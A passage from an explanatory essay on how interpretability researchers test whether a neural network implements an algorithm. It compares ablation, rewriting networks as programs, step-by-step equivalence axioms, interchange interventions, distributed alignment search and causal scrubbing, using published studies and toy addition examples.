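Gao and colleagues use mean ablation but say that full confidence would require some version of causal scrubbing, a stricter method that replaces supposedly irrelevant values with values from other inputs instead of a fixed average. Their circuits do not fully pass it. They also adjusted the scale and offset of each pruned network's output scores, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

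Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so this approach is unlikely to explain the largest models directly. But it has since led to even finer explanations of small models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

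### Scores that depend on the method

The 87% for the indirect-object circuit depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. They described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, ablated the individual connections instead, and the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger lead than the full network did. Resampling tended to give lower scores than mean ablation.

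The scores behind the average also varied widely between sentences, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the network on average but not on many individual inputs.

The choice of ablation method matters partly because resampling does not change information that is the same for every input. Miller and colleagues built a small transformer from a known program that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. One connection gives an attention head information about each token's position, which does not vary between inputs. The connection therefore seems unnecessary under resampling but essential under zero ablation, which destroys the information.

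Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. For the indirect-object task, they recommend zero ablation if the explanation should include how the network comes to output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should cover only the choice between names. On this view, the two methods can give different scores that are both correct, as long as researchers state which question they are asking.

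Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that optimal ablation does have a special status among ablation methods. Ablating a component can cause damage by deleting information that the network needs, and also by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. For example, an activation taken from a sentence about Alice may lead later layers to treat the current sentence as if it were about Alice. Only the damage from deleted information reflects what the component contributed.

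Their solution is to replace the activation with the constant a* that does the least damage on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the network's normal output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. For Left with squared error, a* is 11, the same as the mean. In a real network a* usually differs from the mean, and Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent.

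No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than a*, because every constant does at least as much damage as a*, and so does a random choice among constants. For the median component in the indirect-object task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage in the older measurements therefore came from spoofing.

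Optimal ablation also makes the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand look better. Under the other methods, automated searches found circuits with fewer connections that did about 85% less damage than theirs. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on theirs by only 29%.

But optimal ablation is also a more lenient test, because the researcher chooses the constants that best help the remaining parts imitate the full network. Those constants can help an incorrect circuit as well as a correct one. Failing this test is therefore strong evidence against a circuit, while passing it is weaker evidence for the circuit.

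### Parts that compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the right name's lead fell by only 5%, though they had expected the network to fail. The drop was small because other heads began to copy the name instead, including some that had behaved quite differently before the ablation. Wang and colleagues suggest the cause may be dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy.

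Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation in several model families on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between inputs. One cause was a normalisation step near the output, which rescales the remaining signals when a component is removed.

Removing a component may cause little damage even if it contributes heavily to the normal network's output, because later parts can compensate. Researchers can partly address this by measuring the component's direct effect on the output before later parts respond, as Wang and colleagues did to identify the name movers. They can also remove groups of components together, as in the completeness test, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially. Interactions between heads complicate experiments that swap internal values too, and a network may contain several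 circuits that are each sufficient for the same behaviour.

### Comparing circuits with chance

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should score higher than the full network on about half of the inputs and lower on the other half.
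- **Independence:** after removing the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full network's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a random connection that someone has added to it.

Two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs passed all three tests. None of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained models passed the equivalence test. The circuit that continues repeated sequences passed the other two tests, and the one that completes Python documentation passed only minimality. The indirect-object circuit failed all three, as did a circuit in GPT-2 small for predicting that a war ends in a later year than it began.

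The tests are demanding, and a circuit can fail them without being arbitrary. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections with little effect, and they could remove about half from the circuit that compares years.

Shi and colleagues also found that the amount of damage can be a misleading measure of a circuit's quality. With one form of resampling, removing the indirect-object circuit did more damage than removing every connection in the network, but this did not happen with zero ablation. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no discrepancy, and they did not measure how often these tests miss a real one.

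### Lesions to a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied ablation to a system that engineers already understood completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip, running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then disabled its transistors one at a time and checked which games still started.

Disabling some transistors stopped only one of the games. The transistors carry out basic operations such as addition, and the games depend on those operations in different ways. A researcher who didn't know the chip's design might instead conclude that it contained "Donkey Kong transistors". The lesion results were accurate but did not reveal the underlying operations.

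Defenders of ablation can reply that this was a crude version of the method. Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time, recorded only whether a game started and did not test whether any group of transistors was sufficient. Interpretability researchers can use finer measurements and choose more meaningful components. These improvements would better show which parts matter, but not how those parts work. Someone who kept only the transistors that Donkey Kong needs would still have to work out how the smaller chip runs the game.

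### Locating a computation and identifying it

Left and Right are a simple example of the same gap. Left stores a + b, and Right stores b + c. If the inputs are random whole numbers from 1 to 10, the two sums have the same distribution, so ablating either one causes exactly the same average damage under every method in the table above. The scores show that each program needs its stored value, but not which sum that value represents.

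A researcher could learn more by looking at individual errors. After mean ablation, Left's output is off by exactly a + b − 11, up to sign, and Right's by b + c − 11. But the researcher needs a hypothesis about what the program stores to recognise this pattern, and the evidence then comes from comparing the errors with that hypothesis.

The same is true of the real cases. Wang and colleagues inferred what the name movers do from their attention patterns and a separate test of whether they copy names. Nanda and colleagues relied on formulas, and Gao and colleagues examined the weights and activations. Khadka likewise describes the automated method as searching for circuits without interpreting what each component computes.

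Of the five claims that "implements" can express, ablation most directly supports the first, that a component matters. It can also support part of the third, by showing that the network uses some activations, but other evidence has to establish which variable they carry. The addition network comes closest to providing both kinds of evidence, because Nanda and colleagues removed quantities that the algorithm defines.

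Ablation also provides evidence about the fifth claim, that nothing else contributes. If the network still performs the task when only the circuit is kept, the other parts are unnecessary under that ablation, but redundant parts can still contribute in the normal network. The completeness test is designed to detect such parts, and the best-known circuit failed the hardest version of this test.

The second and fourth claims are that the network matches a particular algorithm, in its outputs or its steps. Ablation compares the network only with a damaged copy of itself, so to support these claims, a researcher has to write down the algorithm and compare the network with it.

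## The case for rewriting the network as a program and comparing the two

Someone who understands how a mechanism works should be able to build another that works the same way. For a neural network, this means writing the claimed algorithm as a separate program, or as a new network with hand-set weights, and comparing it with the original. Anyone can read the program line by line, whereas a circuit that still works after the rest of the network is ablated runs on trained weights that perhaps nobody understands.

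The program also produces a definite output for every input, including those its author never studied, so any new input could disprove the claim. Researchers can use methods from software engineering to compare the program with the network. On the strongest version of this view, a researcher who can't write the program hasn't finished explaining the network, however many ablations support the explanation.

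### Curve detectors built by hand

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, rebuilt part of InceptionV1, a Google image classifier. Some of its neurons respond to curves at particular orientations. *Curve Detectors*, an earlier study in the same project, explains that these neurons make a good test case because they seem only a modest step beyond edge detectors, which researchers widely agree exist in such networks. Artificial curves are also easy to generate.

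Cammarata and colleagues worked out from the weights how the network builds curve-detecting neurons from neurons that detect lines and edges. They then used the core ideas to build a small network by hand. When they showed both networks synthetic curves, the hand-built neurons responded roughly as the learned ones did across a range of radii and orientations.

If the account had left out an essential step, the hand-made neurons would probably not have worked. But any good curve detector responds to curves, so similar responses alone can't show that two detectors work the same way. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this method comes mainly from the weights the researchers read.

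### Automata and the search for counterexamples

Recurrent networks are natural to rewrite as finite automata because both read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a state after each symbol. A recurrent network's state is a list of numbers. An automaton has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string contains an even number of 1s needs only two states.

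Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, did this for networks that accept or reject strings. Their method has four steps:

1. A standard learning algorithm called L* runs the network on chosen strings and builds the smallest automaton that fits the results.
2. The method divides the network's possible states into a few regions, which gives a second, rougher automaton.
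3. It follows both automata through the same strings until they conflict, then runs the network to see which one is wrong.
4. If the first automaton is wrong, L* uses the string to build a better one. If the second is wrong, the method splits one of its regions. The search then starts again.

Every counterexample is genuine, because the network itself has classified the string. The search ends when the two automata agree or time runs out. Weiss and colleagues note that agreement does not guarantee that either automaton is equivalent to the network.

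They compared this search with random testing on two networks that recognise balanced parentheses mixed with letters. Each automaton that L* proposed was correct up to some depth of nesting, and each counterexample extended that depth by one level. In 400 seconds, the guided search reached a depth of eight on both networks, while random testing reached two on one and three on the other. The guided search also found an unbalanced string that one network wrongly accepted, although that network had classified about 44,600 training strings without error.

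Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that it accepted "25.net", which isn't an email address. Random testing found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

### What agreement on samples shows

The email network shows how to interpret a perfect test score. As with any two programs, n random tests all miss a disagreement on a fraction p of inputs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the largest p that the tests leave plausible at 95% confidence:

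p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

With 2,000 tests and no mismatch, the error rate is therefore below about 0.15%. This limit applies only to strings drawn the same way as the test set, so the discovery of "25.net" doesn't contradict it. Weiss and colleagues made their invalid test strings by altering valid addresses, and strings that the network misclassifies must be rare among those.

The limit also applies only if the researcher chose the program before seeing the test results. If the researcher tries m candidate programs on the same inputs and keeps one that passes, the limit rises to about ln(20m)/n. For 1,000 candidates, that is roughly 10/n instead of 3/n. Automated methods often generate many candidates, so the final comparison needs fresh inputs.

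### Programs extracted automatically

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extracted Python programs from recurrent networks with a method called MIPS. They trained small networks on 62 tasks involving lists of whole numbers or bits. MIPS looks for clusters among a network's states, labels the clusters with bits or whole numbers, and searches for the simplest formulas that describe how the labels change.

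One network added binary numbers. Its states formed four clusters, which MIPS mapped to two bits: the current digit of the answer and the carry. The resulting program adds column by column and carries to the next, as people do on paper. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers. This proof covers only the program, so the network could still make a mistake on an untested pair.

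MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved if the program performed it perfectly, and did not score how well the program matched the network's internal steps. From a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, MIPS produced two programs that give the same answers. One stores the last five numbers and adds them. The other starts its variables at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and updates them by rules that look meaningless. The programs differ because of clean-up steps that mostly change the coordinates in which MIPS describes the network's state, so the outputs give no reason to prefer the readable program.

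Transformers are harder to rewrite because they have no single state that changes from symbol to symbol. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first translated the whole network into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The translation is exact if simple linear operations can stand in for the network's normalisation layers, but the resulting program is enormous because it has a separate variable for each path through the network. They then deleted or simplified parts of the program as long as its predictions still matched the network's.

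For one task, finding the most frequent character in a string, the translation of a four-layer network had 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced it to three lines, which count the characters and choose the one with the highest count. The translation of a one-layer network for the same task went from 56 lines to an equivalent three.

Huang and colleagues called a decompilation successful if the program made the same predictions as the network, at every position that counted in training, on at least 90% of inputs. Where a network had learned to handle inputs longer than those in training, the method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of the 14 formal languages. It failed on the three algorithmic tasks and three languages where no network generalised this way. They interpret the failures as a sign that those networks contain no short program to find, although they accept that the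 method can also miss one that exists.

This is stronger evidence than a program that only matches the network's outputs, because each remaining line comes from an identifiable part of the network. However, the pruning is a form of ablation, so it can delete a redundant route that the network normally uses. With a 90% threshold, a second mechanism could also decide the other 10% of cases.

### Programs in place of attention heads

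Nobody has rewritten a whole language model as a readable program, but researchers can replace some parts with programs. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to write a Python program for each of the 1,664 attention heads in four models, for about $150 in total. Each program reads the text and predicts how much attention the head pays to each token. The original network still supplies the information that the head moves.

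Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of the heads in three models, starting with those the programs fitted best. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, went up by as little as 16% on average.

That result has to be compared with the effect of deleting the same heads. In GPT-2 small and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the programs did less damage than deletion at every level tested. In TinyLlama, a smaller model, the two did about equal damage until roughly a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Hayes and colleagues conclude that many of the first heads they replaced contributed little. Successfully replacing such a head is almost no evidence that the program describes it correctly.

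For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 small, the best-fitting program was one Claude had written for another head. Many heads may do similar things, or the measure of fit may be too coarse to tell them apart.

### Simplified models on new inputs

A program can match a network on familiar inputs but not on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The trained networks predicted closing brackets almost perfectly in new arrangements, and were right about 75% of the time in sequences with deeper nesting.

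Friedman and colleagues then simplified the vectors that control attention in the second layer, as researchers often do before interpreting a network. Keeping only the four most important dimensions barely changed the predictions on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original model still predicted correctly, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have concluded that the network generalised worse than it did.

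Another simplification, in which Friedman and colleagues made the second layer put all its attention on the single highest-scoring position, had the opposite effect. This version matched the original well except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. It therefore failed to reproduce one of the original's weaknesses, and predicting such weaknesses is one of the main reasons for studying a network. The researchers also studied models that predict computer code, and found gaps between the original and simplified versions when they moved from Java to other programming languages.

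One cause is that a simplification usually keeps whatever varies most in a sample of activations, which isn't always what the network needs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which its activations varied most, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

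A researcher can reduce this risk by testing on inputs unlike those used to find the explanation. Huang and colleagues used sequences of up to 150 tokens both to simplify their programs and to measure how well they matched the network, so their scores don't show how well the programs would match on longer sequences. No researcher can test every kind of input, but they can also check whether the program's intermediate steps match the network's.

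### Comparing every step

To compare a network with a program, Palumbo and colleagues divide both into the same number of steps and define two maps for each step i. The abstraction map αᵢ computes the values of the program's variables from the network's activations. The concretisation map γᵢ turns values of those variables into activations that the rest of the network can use. Together, the maps make explicit the alignment map in a complete implementation claim, and γᵢ adds a way to write values back into the network.

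Let N(x) be the network's answer on input x, Nᵢ(x) its activations after i steps, and Aᵢ(x) the program's variables after i steps. Let fᵢ be step i of the program alone, and Rᵢ the part of the network after step i. Palumbo and colleagues state four axioms. Each requires an equation to hold at every step i with probability at least 1 − ε over inputs x drawn from a stated distribution.

**Prefix equivalence:** running the program from the start gives the values that the network holds.

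αᵢ(Nᵢ(x)) = Aᵢ(x)

**Component equivalence:** a single step of the program, starting from the network's own previous values, gives the network's next values.

αᵢ(Nᵢ(x)) = fᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Nᵢ₋₁(x)))

**Prefix replaceability:** if the program performs the first i steps and the network does the rest, the answer stays the same.

N(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Aᵢ(x)))

**Component replaceability:** if the program performs only step i, the answer stays the same.

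N(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(fᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Nᵢ₋₁(x)))))

These axioms can separate Left and Right, the two programs that add three numbers in different orders. Suppose a network runs Right, so that after the first step it holds only a and b + c. Someone claims it runs Left, which holds a + b and c at that point. On the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2, the network holds the same two values, 1 and 5, but Left's stored sum is 3 for the first input and 4 for the second. No abstraction map can recover two different sums from identical activations, so prefix equivalence fails even though the outputs always agree.

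Such tests are weak evidence unless the maps are simple. If a map can be any function, it can perform part of the algorithm itself, and the researcher can mistake a calculation they put into the map for one the network performs. Palumbo and colleagues suggest restrictions such as allowing only linear maps.

### Why small errors compound

Checking each step separately may not be enough, because small errors can add up. If each step can differ from the network on up to a fraction ε₀ of inputs, and those inputs vary from step to step, the program could differ from the network on a fraction as large as i × ε₀ after i steps. With an error of 1% per step, that could be 20% of inputs after 20 steps and all of them after 100.

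Replacing steps is even riskier. Palumbo and colleagues could derive a similar limit for replaceability only under strong assumptions, including that every step of the network is reversible. One reason is that the concretisation map can produce activations unlike any the network produces itself, and these may affect later layers in unexpected ways.

### A network that solves logic puzzles

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x or not y", and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Each problem had ten clauses and up to five variables, so there were at most 32 possible choices. The network answered 99.76% of test problems correctly.

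The claimed program reads the ten clauses, evaluates the formula under various choices of true and false for its variables, and answers "satisfiable" if the formula is true under any of them. In the network, 34 neurons in the second layer perform the evaluations. Palumbo and colleagues described these neurons in two ways. In the simple description, a neuron switches on if the formula is true under any choice on a short list. The more detailed description uses a small decision tree for each neuron, so that the formula being true under one choice can also switch a neuron off.

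The table gives the highest error rate consistent with the test results at 95% confidence.

| Step | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evaluate, simple description | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Evaluate, decision trees | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Answer, after simple description | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
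| Answer, after decision trees | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

The figure of 0.004% is the 3/n limit, because the first step matched on all 80,000 test formulas. This comparison treats "x or y" and "y or x" as the same clause. If the order has to match too, the error rises to 84.9%. Ignoring the order is reasonable here because order has little effect on the second layer, but the error rate depends heavily on how a match is defined.

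The most important result, from the second step, is that a researcher who compared only outputs would choose the less accurate account of what the network does inside. The simple description has the lower error on answers, 0.3% against 1.3%, but it is much less accurate about the neurons, getting at least one of the 34 wrong on up to 30.9% of formulas against 18.2%.

The replacement results also depend on the activation value that the concretisation map gives to neurons that are on. The abstraction map counts a neuron as on if its activation exceeds 0.5, but the concretisation map sets an "on" neuron to 2. Without this extra strength, replacing the first two steps with the decision trees changed the network's answer on about 25% of formulas, and replacing them with the simple description changed it on 13.5%. In the real network, several neurons often have to respond moderately at once to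 produce the answer "satisfiable". The program's final step omits this, because it requires only one success.

To show how errors spread, Palumbo and colleagues damaged the program's first step, giving each clause a 1% chance of being replaced by a random one. Each formula has ten clauses, so this corrupts nearly 10% of formulas. The results of the component tests for the two later steps did not change. The prefix tests detected the damage, and with the decision trees the error in the final answer rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

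### Addition modulo 113 again

The second test case was the claim by Nanda and colleagues that a network adds modulo 113 by rotating points on circles. Their evidence resembled the two component axioms, so Palumbo and colleagues added the two prefix tests. They found no mismatch on the n ≈ 8,900 questions outside the training set, which gives an upper limit of 3/n, or 0.034%, on the error.

This number makes the match on the second step look stronger than it is. In that step, the program calculates the sine and cosine of the combined angle for each of five frequencies. Such values can't be expected to match exactly, so Palumbo and colleagues treated two sets of values as equal if they had the same effect on the later steps of both the network and the program. The test of the second step is therefore largely a test of outputs.

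When Palumbo and colleagues instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the error rate was 100%. Rounding is a harsh test because all ten values have to agree. If each were off by 0.05, independently of the others, about 99.9% of inputs would fail. The result is compatible with a network that follows the formulas approximately, but it rules out the claim that the network's values equal the program's to one decimal place. They acknowledge that the looser definition limits how well the axioms can check the internal behaviour.

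### From matching outputs to matching steps

Matching outputs support the second of the five claims that "implements" can express, that the network and the algorithm give the same answers. When there are too many inputs to test them all, random tests put an upper bound on the error rate for typical inputs, and a guided search is better at finding exceptions.

The equivalence axioms add evidence that the algorithm's variables are present in the network and change as they do in the algorithm. The replaceability axioms add evidence that later layers can use those variables to produce the answer. When all four axioms hold with small errors and simple maps, they support the third and fourth claims much better than outputs can. For the 2-SAT network, this support is strong for the clause-reading step but only partial for the evaluation step.

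Replacement also provides some evidence for the fifth claim, that nothing else contributes. In the 2-SAT network, the concretisation map for the first step writes a standard activation for each clause and fills every other position with an average. This removes anything else the first layer passed on, yet the answer changes on at most 4.2% of formulas. This kind of evidence is weaker in networks with parallel branches, because if two branches carry the same information, a wrong description of one may not change the answer while the other still works. Palumbo and colleagues propose replacing many parts at once to detect this, but nobody can yet run that test efficiently.

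All four axioms compare the network and the program on the same input, so every variable has its usual value for that input. They do not establish whether the network would respond as the program predicts if one variable changed while the others stayed the same. Testing this for Left would mean overwriting a + b with 10 and checking whether the output becomes 10 + c.

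## The case for swapping internal values and predicting the result

An algorithm determines both the values its variables take on each input and what would happen if one of those values were different. Philosophers call statements about what would happen in such cases counterfactuals, and many interpretability researchers treat them as the core of an implementation claim. On this view, a network implements an algorithm if changing a value inside the network always has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm.

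In its strongest form, this view is that a system has a given causal structure if the right counterfactuals are true of it (*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, 2021). If a network and an algorithm agree on all of these counterfactuals, it makes no sense to ask whether the network really runs the algorithm or only behaves as if it did.

Networks also suit this test unusually well because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers can measure and change every activation exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that ablations suit claims about which components matter, but not claims about what information each component processes. A swap can test the second kind of claim because it replaces one piece of information with another,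 and researchers can use the claimed algorithm to predict the new answer.

### Importing a value from another input

A researcher could overwrite an activation with any number, but an arbitrary number may be unlike anything the network normally produces. An interchange intervention avoids this by taking the new value from a run on another input. It has three steps:

1. Run the network and the algorithm on a source input, and record the value of the chosen activations and of the matching variable.
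2. Run both on a base input, but overwrite the activations and the variable with the recorded values.
3. Compare the two outputs.

Suppose the base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 7. Left stores a + b, which is 9 for the source input, so putting that value into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. Right stores b + c, which is 12 for the source input, so putting that value into the base run gives 1 + 12 = 13. The two programs give the same answer on every ordinary input but different answers after this swap.

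A single swap may not distinguish every pair of candidates. The table includes the third program, which stores a + c and then adds b.

| Program | Imported variable | Output with source 4, 5, 7 | Output with source 4, 6, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | a + b | 12 | 13 |
| Right | b + c | 13 | 15 |
| Third program | a + c | 13 | 14 |

The first source input cannot distinguish Right from the third program, but the second distinguishes all three. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

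This score can be very low even if the network answers every input correctly. Suppose a network runs Right, and a researcher mistakes the activations that hold b + c for ones that hold a + b. After a swap, the network's output matches Left's prediction only when a and c differ between the two inputs by the same amount. With random whole numbers from 1 to 10, this happens for 6.7% of input pairs.

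### Causal abstraction

The theory behind these tests is called causal abstraction. Let h be a group of activations in the network N, and let V be the variable of the algorithm A that corresponds to it. The alignment map τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. A is a causal abstraction of N if, for every input x and every permitted value i of h,

τ(N[h ← i](x)) = A[V ← τ(i)](τ(x))

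On the left, the network runs on x with h fixed at i, and τ then translates the resulting state. On the right, τ first translates x and i, and the algorithm then runs on the translated input with V fixed at the translated value. The two results must match, including when a researcher fixes several variables at once.

In practice, nobody knows what τ should say about an activation value that never occurs. Geiger and colleagues therefore permit only values that the network produces on some source input x′, and assign each the value that V has on x′. If two source inputs produce the same activations but different values of V, no such map exists and the claim fails. Interchange intervention accuracy is then the share of pairs x, x′ for which the outputs satisfy

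N[h ← h(x′)](x) = A[V ← V(x′)](x)

When x and x′ are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the equation only compares the network's ordinary output with the algorithm's. A perfect score over all pairs therefore requires the two outputs to match on every input.

When a task has few possible inputs, researchers can test every swap. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for a task they call hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The claimed algorithm first decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. If the first pair matches and the second doesn't, the answer is "false". Replacing the internal value for the first pair with one from an input whose first pair doesn't match should change the answer to "true".

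With three shapes there are 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs. Pairing each base input with one source gives 6,561 combinations, and using a separate source for each of the two variables gives 531,441. The network and the algorithm agreed on all of them. This test is as conclusive as an exhaustive test of outputs, and it also covers the intermediate values.

In larger domains, experiments can test only a sample of the possible swaps, so a perfect score doesn't rule out rare failures. Averaging the results can also hide them. The theory allows stricter measures, such as the largest mismatch over all interventions, but most experiments report the average.

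### Finding a variable that is spread across neurons

To test a variable, a researcher has to know where the network stores it. The obvious candidates are single neurons or groups of neurons, but a network can spread one variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a tiny example. Their network computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false:

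h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The answer is "true" if the output is positive, which happens only when p and q are both 1. Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ stores p. If the guess is right, importing h₁ from the source input (p = 1, q = 1) into the base input's run (p = 0, q = 1) should change the answer to "true". But importing h₁ = 0.60 gives an output of 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays "false".

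The guess fails because h₁ and h₂ are p and q rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives two coordinates, the first equal to p and the second to q. If the researcher swaps the first coordinate and then reapplies the rotation, the output is 0.08 and the answer is "true", as predicted.

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, proposed by Geiger, Wu and colleagues, learns it. The method keeps the network's weights fixed, rotates a layer's activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to the one the algorithm predicts.

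They tested this on a small network trained to perfect accuracy on hierarchical equality. For the algorithm that checks each pair separately, the best rotation of the first layer reached 100% interchange accuracy. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60%, and the unrotated alignment closest to the learned one reached 73%. An alternative algorithm, whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, stayed near the 50% chance level even with learned rotations.

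The contrast between the two algorithms is the important result, because both give perfect answers and the search was run for both. The 100% figure is a little inflated because it is the best of three attempts, measured on the same kind of swaps used to learn the rotation.

### How much a learned match shows

A search powerful enough to find a hidden variable may also find a match that reveals little about how the network works. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested this by applying the method to untrained networks with random weights. The method could not raise the score above chance in small networks. But the score rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because the search had many more random mechanisms to choose from. The search would have even more freedom if it used arbitrary maps instead of rotations.

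Even a perfect score can be misleading about where a trained network does a calculation. The same researchers studied BERT, an early Google language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". The claimed algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the differing word in the first sentence implies the one in the second. Distributed alignment search found a place for both variables with 100% interchange accuracy.

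They then used a second rotation to split the part that seemed to hold the relation between the words into two pieces, one for the identity of each word, with an accuracy of up to 98%. The network had apparently stored the two words side by side, and later layers worked out the relation. Importing both words has the same effect as importing their relation, so the first test could not show which of the two the network had stored. When they tried to split the "first pair matches" variable of the hierarchical-equality network in the same way, accuracy stayed at chance, because that network had already computed the relation by that point.

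A swap shows that later layers can obtain the variable from the chosen activations, but not that the network has already computed it there. To find out whether it has, researchers must also test more detailed hypotheses.

### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, researchers usually change one or a few variables and predict a new answer. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a test in which researchers make many swaps at once and predict no change. If an algorithm explains a network's behaviour, they should be able to swap activations that represent the same value, and replace anything the algorithm doesn't mention with its value on a random input, without changing that behaviour.

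The test works backwards from the output:

1. Choose a reference input at random.
2. For each part that matters to the output under the hypothesis, choose a random input on which the matching variable has the same value as on the reference input.
3. For the parts that supposedly don't matter, choose any random input.
4. Treat each input from step 2 as a new reference input for the part in question, and repeat the process for whatever feeds into that part, until reaching the network's own inputs.
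5. Run the network with all these replacements and measure its loss. Average the result over many reference inputs.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a network runs Left, and the reference input is 1, 2, 3. The output depends on a + b = 3 and c = 3. For a + b, the test might use the input 2, 1, 9, whose first two numbers also add to 3. The test then takes a from another input with a = 2, such as 2, 8, 4, and b from one with b = 1, such as 7, 1, 5. For c, it might use 6, 6, 3. The network receives its three numbers from three different inputs, but it should still output 2 + 1 + 3 = 6, the correct answer for the reference input. If the network ran Right instead, the mixture would usually produce a wrong answer.

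Redwood Research reports the result as the percentage of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_normal)

L_normal is the network's ordinary loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_random is its loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. A score of 100% means that the swaps left the average loss unchanged. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* warns that the score is not very meaningful as a fraction, and that it can exceed 100% or fall below zero. Shuffled answers are also an easy baseline to beat, since a network that ignored its input and made suitably uncertain predictions would have a loss below L_random and score above zero.

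### Parentheses and repeated sequences

Redwood Research first tested its own earlier account of how a small transformer decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The first of its three claims was that three attention heads supply the important information. Two of them check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and contains equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before its partner opens. The other two claims were about where the heads get their information, one covering the first two heads and the other covering the third.

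The first and second parts together recovered 88% of the loss, the first and third recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%. The most detailed version mixed activations from as many as 51 inputs in a single run, so it had many more chances to fail. Redwood Research concluded that the account was reasonably accurate but subtly wrong in several ways.

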